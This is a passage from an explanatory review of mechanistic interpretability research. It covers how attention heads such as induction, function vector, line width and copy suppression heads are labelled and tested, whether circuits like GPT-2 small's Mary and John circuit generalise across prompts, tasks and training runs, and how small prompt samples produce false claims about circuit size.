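Olsson and colleagues' main hypothesis was that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLPs. They had no ablations for their largest models, and they described the evidence that induction heads are responsible for *most* in-context learning in those models as correlational.

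Olsson et al. (2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives worked examples of a task and then a new case. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses both measures to compare induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. For instance, if a prompt lists words and their opposites, adding these heads' outputs to the model's activations on a different prompt can make it give opposites there too.

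To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts:

function vector score = P(right answer with replacement) − P(right answer without it)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.05 after the shuffling and 0.09 once the head's output is replaced. The head's score is then 0.04.

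Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by function vector score with the top 2% by induction score in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The induction score measures only attention, not whether the head copies anything. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by between 5% and 15% in the other five. Even so, function vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were typically around the same percentiles for function vector score.

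The overlap made the ablations hard to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by rank, removing function vector heads did more damage to few-shot accuracy, but removing induction heads also did more than removing random ones. They then repeated the experiment and spared any induction head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. The results now differed sharply:

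| Heads ablated, with overlap spared | Few-shot accuracy | Advantage of later tokens over earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | Large drop, especially in bigger models | Smaller drop |
| Induction heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger drop in models above 345 million parameters |

So the original claim and its apparent refutation were partly about different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three newer models. Two of them, which had gained layers during training or reused the same layers several times, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, even for few-shot tasks.

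The comparison between function vector heads and induction heads is not quite even, because the two labels describe different kinds of property. Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for where they attend on random tokens, so one would expect the function vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. The researchers guarded against the most direct form of circularity by choosing the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others.

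Their result also seems to conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's experiment on repeated letter sequences. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function vectors, so heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. But blocking only the heads' induction attention reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the heads entirely, which suggests that induction itself mattered. Induction is also unusually well suited to recognising a repeated pair of letters, so induction heads may matter a great deal for such tasks but little for few-shot tasks on average.

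A head can also change category during training, so a label that fits it in the finished model may be wrong earlier on. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head become an induction head. They think induction may be a step towards the more complex function vector mechanism, but they also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once.

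The term "function vector head" also needs refining. Feucht and colleagues found that in both Llama models, the head with the highest function vector score also had the highest concept copying score. As groups, however, the two kinds of head had different effects. Patching concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt made Llama-2-7b output the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads instead kept the original word's meaning but changed the output language. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads by their sensitivity to the answers in the examples, and found that some write the demonstrated rule while others work against it. This split appeared for two families of rules in all three Pythia models tested.

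### Looking at heads on ordinary text

Many head labels are based on a single task, and one way to check them is to see what else the head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for examining a head across a large sample of ordinary text. The tool shows where the head attends most strongly and which features account for that attention and for the head's output. The case studies are of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

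The first of them shows why random tokens are not enough. One head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", though "gleam" hadn't occurred before. The end of "gleam" had a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matched a feature at the line break for following an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, but its matching was looser. Luger and colleagues calculate their induction score on ordinary text, but it still counts only exact repetitions of a token, so it misses matches like this one.

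#### The line width head

Earlier work had identified a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model track line length. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776".

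The head might process token patterns in the same way even when they look different to a person. Luger and colleagues therefore plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours, which covered most of the examples they looked at, formed separate clusters in all three plots. They are fairly confident that the head performs several unrelated functions. They have not yet done the most direct test, which is to split the head into three, each with one behaviour, and check whether the three together reproduce the original.

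Even the description of one job needed correction. The examples suggested that the head responds to any year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A head can combine several behaviours more easily than a neuron can. A neuron always writes in one direction, so later components need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head can write in many directions, so later components may be able to distinguish its behaviours from its output alone. It would then be misleading to look for a single correct name for the line width head. It is enough to name its three behaviours and refer to the head by its number.

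#### The answer selection head

Another head was labelled for its behaviour on multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct option and copies that option's letter to the output. None of the text that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. This time the plots of queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

The features were more informative. On a multiple-choice question, a feature for being about to give an answer matched a feature for "correct answer". When the text called for classifying a sentiment or continuing a dialogue between two speakers, other features matched in the same way. In each case, the head seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues also measured which features were most similar to "correct answer" when compared through the head's key weights. The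 closest were other markers of relevant content, even though these features had little in common in the residual stream. For the years behaviour of the line width head, by contrast, the closest features all concerned years.

"Answer selection" therefore seems to be one case of a broader job, working out what is about to come up again in the text. The researchers' best guess is that this is the head's only job, but they have studied just a handful of examples. They also point out that "relevant content" is too vague to test. With a precise description, they could check every example for exceptions.

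#### The same-set suppression head

The last head attends mostly between places, people and teams. From "Knicks" it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but from "Nets" it did not, although Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head tends not to attend between things that belong together. To test this, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

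The weights supported this finding. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the head's query for a country and its keys for cities averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for other cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was positive (0.17), so the head's weights reverse the sign.

The results on ordinary text fit the hypothesis less neatly. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, clearly above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so belonging to a different country explains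 only part of the original attention. Many other examples did not fit the pattern clearly or had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

The label also describes only which positions the head avoids. The experiments did not test what the head writes or whether the rest of the model uses that output.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

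A better name can make a head less puzzling, as happened with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. It was originally called a negative name mover, and it is hard to see why a model would learn to lower the score of its own answer.

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied the head on ordinary text and described its function as copy suppression. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* describes such heads as suppressing tokens from the context that earlier components predict too strongly. This improves the model's calibration, so its probabilities better match how often it is right. On the Mary and John prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the text, so a copy suppression head lowers its logit.

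The new label applies to more text. It also explains why the negative name movers pushed less against the correct name after Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. If a head suppresses whatever earlier components predict, ablating the name movers leaves it less to suppress.

"Suppression" means different things in "copy suppression" and "same-set suppression". A copy suppression head lowers the *logits* of tokens it attends to. The same-set suppression head lowers its own *attention* to certain tokens, and its effect on their logits is unknown. Someone who knew only the two labels might well assume the heads do similar things.

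### McDermott's warning

Computer scientists were arguing about such names long before transformers existed. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He called these names wishful mnemonics because they described what the programmer hoped the code would do. He suggested renaming such a routine something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood anything.

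Circuit researchers are in a somewhat better position because they usually choose a name after at least one experiment, but McDermott's test is still useful. If we replace "S-inhibition head" with "head 8.10", Wang and colleagues' argument still holds, because patching shows that head 8.10 and the other heads in its group change where the name movers attend. The argument that induction heads must drive few-shot learning because learning from examples *is* induction fails the test, since it depends on the word. Olsson and colleagues chose the term by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which a person expects a past pattern to continue, but their scores measure something much narrower.

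The names of whole circuits can mislead in the same way. The evidence shows that GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs only once, which is always the indirect object in the test sentences, but calling the circuit "indirect object identification" suggests that the model analyses grammar.

### Conventions for labels

The most useful rule suggested by the cases above is to name a head or circuit after the property that the experiment measured. If a researcher has only measured attention on repeated random tokens, "prefix-matching head" is accurate, but "induction head" would also imply copying. A label for a role in one task should include the task's name, as in "negative on the Mary and John task".

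The first mention of a label should also give the model, the head's number and the cut-off. Other researchers need these details to know which heads to test, and the number identifies a head only within one model: head 10.7 in another network is a different head. The table gives fuller descriptions of some labels in this section.

| Short label | Description at first mention |
|---|---|
| Induction head | Head 5.5 of GPT-2 small, in the top 10% for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens |
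| S-inhibition head | Head 8.10 of GPT-2 small, which reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name in two-name sentences |
| Line width head | A head of Claude Haiku 3.5 that links line breaks, parts of long words and the two halves of most years from 1000 to 1986 |
| Same-set suppression head | A head of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in 98% of 185 test sentences, attended from a country to a foreign city more than to the country's own |

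A single exception is a reason to narrow the description, as with the years after 1986, but not to rename the head. A new name is worthwhile when the old behaviour turns out to be one case of a broader one, as with head 10.7. If a head has several unrelated functions, it is better to name the functions than the head. If researchers understand only part of what a head does, as with same-set suppression, they can name that part and refer to the head by its number. When a name changes, the old one should appear beside it so that readers can connect the new work with earlier results.

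There is a good case for short names, even slightly inaccurate ones. A discussion of 26 heads would be hard to follow by number alone, and numbers do not show that two models contain similar heads. A vague but memorable hypothesis can also be more productive than a precise description that nobody remembers. Once researchers had the term "induction head", they could look for such heads in other models and dispute the term itself. The distinctions between token, concept and function vector heads came partly out of that dispute.

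A short name can provide these benefits without including the evidence for it. A paper can define "induction head" once, with its score and cut-off, and use the short name after that. The risk arises when a later paper uses the name without the definition, so each later paper should state its own test even when the name is familiar.

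## Whether a finding holds for other inputs

Wang and colleagues found the Mary and John circuit on sentences built from 15 templates. Whether GPT-2 small uses the same circuit on other inputs is a separate question, and the answer may change as the inputs become less like the original ones. There are four ranges to consider, each wider than the last:

| Range | Example | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
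| New prompts from the same templates | Other names, places and objects | Prompts kept out of the search |
| Reworded or harder prompts | A third person, or the names in the other order | Prompts that differ in one known respect, and a circuit found on them for comparison |
| Other tasks | Giving the colour of an object in a list | An unrelated task as a control, because some components matter for almost everything |
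| Ordinary text | Novels, web pages, code | A random sample of text, chosen without regard to the circuit |

### New prompts from the same templates

Researchers can test a finding on the narrowest range of other inputs by setting some prompts aside. Li and Subramani searched for circuits on 1,000 prompts per task and measured the effects of ablation on 200 others. Using separate prompts guards against a circuit that fits accidental features of the search prompts, but an average over the new prompts could still hide large differences in the effects on individual prompts.

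They therefore also extracted a separate circuit for every search prompt, consisting of the top 10% of components. For each circuit, they calculated the share of its components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons, although ablating the few recurring neurons still did a lot of damage. This suggests that a list of important heads and layers is much more likely to apply to a new prompt than a list of important neurons.

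### Early tests on reworded prompts

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". In the circuit they found, attention heads carry the "32" to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. They scored the model by the total probability of years after 32 minus the total probability of the rest. The circuit kept 89.5% of the model's score. They then tried the same circuit on three other kinds of prompt:

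| Prompt | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| A price range from $1732 to $17… | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

On the list of numbers, GPT-2 small also used one more MLP layer and two more heads. Adding them raised the last figure to 90.3%.

The model did not always use the greater-than circuit on the right prompts. For "1732 is smaller than 17", it relied on other components and repeated "32", although the circuit could have produced a correct answer. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but the model used the circuit and predicted later ones. Testing only prompts that the model answers correctly would have missed both cases.

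Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head Mary and John circuit on sentences that its supposed algorithm cannot handle. As Wang and colleagues had done when testing the model, they repeated both names, this time by inserting "Mary was happy". The algorithm discards every repeated name, so it has no name left to output. In a harder version, "Mary" occurs three times.

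| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", with a logit difference of 2.12, or about 89% of the probability that the two names share. The circuit did even better, but only because of how the researchers had isolated it. They had replaced the input to the duplicate-token heads with averages everywhere except at the second "John", so these heads had no information about the repeated "Mary", and the ablation itself biased the circuit toward the right answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attended more than twice as much to the later mention of "John" as to that of "Mary" in the isolated circuit, but about equally to both in the full model.

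Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the extra mentions of "Mary", which added 10 edges to the original 110 for one extra mention and 20 for two. The circuit's logit difference fell to 77% and 79% of the model's, much closer to its score on the original sentences. A new search by path patching found the same 26 heads. The heads therefore generalise to these sentences, but the three-step algorithm does not. The model seems to choose between two repeated names partly by their order, since it does better when "Mary" comes first.

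### Two tasks in one circuit

Researchers usually assume that the model handles all their search prompts the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. Some prompts were sums, such as "10 + 50 =". Others tested entity binding, in which the model reads what is in each of several boxes and must complete "Box D contains the". The table gives each circuit's faithfulness.

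| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. It was essentially two circuits side by side, but this could not be seen from its faithfulness. The model has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has some 50,000, easily enough for two mechanisms.

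The mixed circuits also worked on both tasks in the other nine combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG. With EAP, a cruder method, they worked on both tasks in seven of nine combinations. One exception was the pair of arithmetic and entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. So a mixed dataset can produce a circuit that works on both tasks, but it doesn't always do so.

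### A transfer test for variants of one task

If two unrelated tasks can share a circuit unnoticed, so can two ways of doing the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the Mary and John task, entity binding, arithmetic and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared variants that differed in one respect, such as difficulty, sentence structure or the kind of word. For variants i and j, the test works as follows:

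1. Find a circuit for each variant, Cᵢ and Cⱼ, using 600 prompts.
2. Run both circuits on Dⱼ, a set of 200 new prompts of variant j, and compare their faithfulness f:

   shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

3. Estimate the noise for each variant. Draw two random samples from its 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and measure how much its own circuit's faithfulness differs between them. Do this 2,000 times and take the difference that only 5% of the draws exceed.
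4. Count the transfer as a failure if the shortfall is larger than the noise for both variants.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction.

One comparison used entity-binding prompts with eight boxes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on such questions scored 0.93, while the circuit for the first box scored 0.27. The shortfall was 0.66, and the noise for entity binding in this model was never above 0.22. In the other direction, the circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first, where the first box's own circuit scored 0.80. The transfer therefore worked in one direction only. (The paper's main text describes the result as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 for the first box's circuit, but its detailed results show that 0.93 belongs to the eighth box's circuit.)

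The table gives the results for all 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions as the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, one of these pairs consisted of ordinary names and labels such as "Person X". But some of the seven barely qualified. In the closest case, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9 points, compared with noise of 5.3.

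The exact totals are uncertain because the test may undercount transfers in one way and overcount them in another. Its noise estimate accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of search prompts. Circuits from two halves of the *same* variant overlapped by only 58%, so some failures may reflect an unlucky search instead of a different mechanism. The test also counts any score above that of the variant's own circuit as a success. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the eight-box circuit scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, while the two-box circuit scored 1.11. This counted as a transfer, although the eight-box circuit's preference for the right answer was about twice as strong as the model's.

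The circuits have to be run to see whether they transfer, because edge overlap is a poor guide. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions, 55% for pairs that transferred in one and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers shared only 36% of their edges, yet on each kind of sum the two circuits worked equally well.

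### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by how the model seems to process them, then searching for a circuit in each group. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the strongest edges that together make up 99% of the total score. They then compress each set of edges into 20 numbers and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.

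When the dataset mixed tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups matched the variants perfectly on Mary and John prompts and were 87–99% pure on entity binding, compared with 50% for random groups.

The circuits from these groups were less convincing. They clearly separated the two variants in four of the seven cases, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Within a single task, the researchers had to specify the number of groups, because their automatic rule typically chose ten when there were only two or three variants. Grouping can suggest where mechanisms differ, but researchers still need a transfer test to check.

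### Several mechanisms within one task

Changing the order of the names is the best-documented case of a small change that alters how a model does a task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found subtle differences between the circuits for "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary". Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. They start with the heads that directly affect the answer and identify the earlier outputs whose removal would stop each head from attending where it does. They repeat this for the earlier heads until they reach the start of the model.

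In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by the order of the names, regardless of wording, while in Pythia-160M they formed smaller groups by wording. Name-mover head 9.9 is in both of GPT-2 small's groups but finds the right name differently in each. In "John and Mary", several heads mark "Mary" as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. In "Mary and John", the right name comes first, so the head must use more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

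A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive rather than conclusive. But Rai and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small also show a difference between the two name orders. On sentences with "John and Mary", the circuit found on the opposite order scored 0.52, while the circuit found on the same order scored 0.85. In the reverse test, the scores were 0.55 and 0.59, a difference within the noise. "Name mover" is a fair label for head 9.9 in both orders, but an explanation of how it finds the name needs to specify the order.

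Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages, with circuits sharing heads but using different signals. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* looks for different mechanisms that the model gemma-2-2b might use to add numbers. It divides sums of two numbers into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number. For each subtask, it ranks every edge of the model by how much ablating that edge changes performance, then correlates the rankings between subtasks. It calls a model "stable" if the average correlation stays above a chosen level however the task is divided. With a cut-off of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family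 from sums with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

The differences in accuracy are evidence that the model treats a + b and b + a differently. The number of families is weaker evidence because it depends on the cut-off, with one family at 0.4 and 64 at 1. Different edge rankings also don't prove that the mechanisms differ, as the arithmetic circuits in Llama show.

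### Reuse in other tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the Mary and John task with a question about colours. The prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask what colour the pencil is. The paper uses GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small is poor at the colour task. The two tasks share 25 of their 32 most important heads (78%). In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from the text. The main difference is that inhibition heads direct the copying heads away from the wrong answer on the Mary and John task, while other heads direct them towards the right answer on the colour task.

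GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The increase alone proves little, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, and the negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The drop in the copying heads' attention to the wrong colours is better evidence, because it is what one would expect from the Mary and John circuit.

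Overlap between tasks can also arise because some components matter for nearly every task. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models. When the components were heads and MLP layers, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were MLP layers, which Merullo and colleagues did not count. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

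Comparing two tasks with a third helps to show whether their similarities are particular to them or general. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads or roles with the Mary and John circuit, so two tasks do not always overlap heavily. Tasks can also appear similar because their answers take the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* found that heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in plain English, but both tasks called for "yes" or "no", so the heads might have helped to produce the answer rather than to weigh the evidence.

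### Ordinary text

There is much less evidence about circuits on ordinary text. Franco and colleagues searched a large text collection for passages that strongly activated the signals from their Mary and John circuits. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, a short description fitted these passages significantly better than random ones. This suggests that the signals have a recognisable meaning outside the templates, but it doesn't show that the circuit affects the model's predictions there. Strongly activating passages are also a biased sample, and a head may do several unrelated things, like the line width head in *HeadVis*.

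A direct test would use a random sample of text. Researchers could find the places where the model has to choose between names, ablate the circuit there, and compare the damage with the effect of ablating random heads in the same layers. They would also need to ablate the circuit elsewhere in the text, because the greater-than circuit was active on prompts where it gave the wrong answer.

### Wrong, or right about a narrower task

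Suppose that a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on its original prompts but only 0.3 on a variant. The original claim may have been wrong, or it may have been right about a narrower task than its name suggests. Four checks can help to decide:

1. Run the full model on the variant. If it can't do the task, the circuit has no behaviour to reproduce. GPT-2 small, for instance, gets about 99% of two-name sentences right but only 61% of those with three people, so a failure there is harder to interpret.
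2. Compare the circuit's heads in isolation with the same heads in the full model. If they attend differently, as head 8.6 did, the ablation may have distorted the test.
3. Ablate the circuit on the variant and leave the rest of the model running. If the model still answers correctly, it probably uses other components there, which favours the narrower reading, unless backup heads are making up for the loss.
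4. If the model fails without the circuit, look for what the circuit lacks on the variant, then ablate those parts on the *original* prompts. If the behaviour changes there too, the circuit was incomplete from the start. If not, it may have been right about its own range.

The edges that Nainani and colleagues added begin at extra mentions of "Mary", which the original sentences don't contain, so the original circuit wasn't wrong to lack them. But the algorithm "discard any name that occurs twice" isn't limited to the original sentences, and it gives no answer for some sentences that the model can complete. The experiment therefore supports the choice of heads but is evidence against the algorithm as a general account. By contrast, the 63 units that Zhang and colleagues added to this circuit helped it reproduce the model's mistakes on ordinary two-name sentences, so the circuit was incomplete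 even for the kind of sentence it was meant to explain.

The extra layer and heads that GPT-2 small uses for lists of numbers might contribute nothing on the sentences about wars, or they might account for some of the 10% of performance that the greater-than circuit failed to reproduce on those sentences. Ablating them there would help to show which is true.

A researcher could misuse the narrower reading to defend any circuit, by restricting the claim to the prompts on which it worked. To avoid this, the narrower task needs a description that doesn't mention the circuit's success and that can be used to predict results on new prompts. "Two-name sentences in which the right name comes first" meets this standard, since anyone can write more of them and test the circuit. A group of prompts that only a clustering algorithm can pick out lacks such a description. Rai and colleagues acknowledge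 that some of their groups may be hard to describe, and that they have no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group.

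## Whether a finding holds in other models

Researchers found the Mary and John circuit in one trained network, and new language models appear much faster than researchers can analyse them. Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models, and called this "universality". In a passage quoted in Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), they say that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they say, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

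### What "the same circuit" can mean

Heads with the same number cannot be expected to do the same job in two separately trained models. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same layer would leave the sum and the model's behaviour unchanged. When someone trains the model again from different starting weights, there is therefore no reason for the same job to fall to head 3. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the small model Pythia-14M keep track of noun phrases. That finding is useful to anyone who works on the same network, but it predicts nothing about another one.

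Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are wired identically. They compare cells by the genes they express, what they connect to and when they are active. Trott proposes five comparable ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

| Correspondence | Sample claim | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Function | All the models have heads that do job X | Effects of interventions in each model |
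| Position | These heads lie about halfway through the layers | Layer numbers, or depth as a share of all layers |
| Development | They appear after about two billion tokens of training | Copies of the model saved during training |
| Relation | They lie in the layer just after the heads that do job Y | Connections between components |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy the same region of weight space | The weights themselves |

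Trott considers function the only strictly necessary criterion. The others can strengthen a case, since two heads that do the same job seem more alike if they also form at the same time and read from the same kinds of head.

Induction heads are Trott's most promising example. They occur in models of many sizes, at similar depths, and form at similar points in training. Trott also counts their relation to previous-token heads as shared across models, because an induction head by definition works together with a previous-token head. This is true only if induction heads are defined by their mechanism. If researchers identified the heads by their behaviour, they need separate evidence of the link in each model.

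### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tested two of the five correspondences on a very simple kind of head. The developers of Pythia had trained several of their models repeatedly with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Trott took nine seeds of each of four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and gave all 36 networks ten English stories to read at 16 points in their training. Each head's score was its average attention from a token to the one before it:

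R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n

In a five-token sentence where the four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, the head scores 0.85.

In all four model sizes, the highest score in the network rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about two billion tokens. The training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in these highest scores. In the larger models, the scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher values.

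Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear, but their location varied much more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across the four model sizes, the heads showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

The timing result is less precise than it looks. Trott reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the curves of two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between those of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and rise once at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a head that formed at step 600 would look the same as one that formed at step 900. The higher scores of larger models may be partly due to their greater number of heads. Pythia-14M has 24 and Pythia-160M has 144, and the highest of 144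 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the typical head is no different.

Trott measured only attention, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what the heads do. The study therefore shows that a certain attention pattern recurs, but not that the heads with that pattern do the same thing. This matters because Xu compared three models and found that heads with similar patterns had very different effects.

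### One head or five

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, did intervene, on ten runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seeds. They measured the size of each run's circuit for the Mary and John task as follows:

1. Patch a set S of attention heads, at the final token only, with their outputs from a prompt that repeats the other name. Count a success if the model now prefers that prompt's answer.
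2. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts. The share of successes is μ(S).
3. Find the smallest set with μ(S) above a cut-off τ. The number of heads in it is the circuit size, M(τ).

All ten runs performed the task with accuracies between 91% and 99%. With a cut-off of 0.9, one head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads, but He and colleagues had ruled out only every individual head and all 10,296 pairs, not every set of three or four. The best individual head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

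Circuit size can change just as much within one run. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads they found grew from one to five.

M(τ) is closer to the smallest number of heads that can switch the answer than to the number that take part in the task. In GPT-2 small, a few S-inhibition heads steer all the name movers, so patching those few could switch the answer even though many other heads help to produce it. The cut-off also exaggerates some differences between runs, since a run whose best head succeeds on 91% of prompts has a size of one, while a run at 89% has a size of at least two. The ten runs may therefore follow the same algorithm but concentrate it in one head to different degrees. The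 experiment does refute any general claim that Pythia-160M passes the answer through a single head, which a researcher with only one of the ten runs might well have made.

### False claims from small samples

A sharp cut-off also makes it easy to test too few prompts. Suppose the cut-off is 90% and a head switches the answer on 89.5% of all prompts. The head still has a nearly 40% chance of succeeding on more than 90 prompts in a random sample of 100. He et al. found the same problem in six models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. When the true success rate was half a percentage point below the claimed minimum, they still accepted the claim 38% of the time using 100 prompts and 16% of the time using 2,000.

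Most false claims are false by a wider margin. The researchers collected 855 claims that one fewer head would be enough, covering the ten Pythia runs at various stages of training and on four tasks. Each claim was false for every set of heads their search had proposed. Samples of 100 prompts supported these claims 12% of the time. The rate was again 38% for claims that were false by at most two points.

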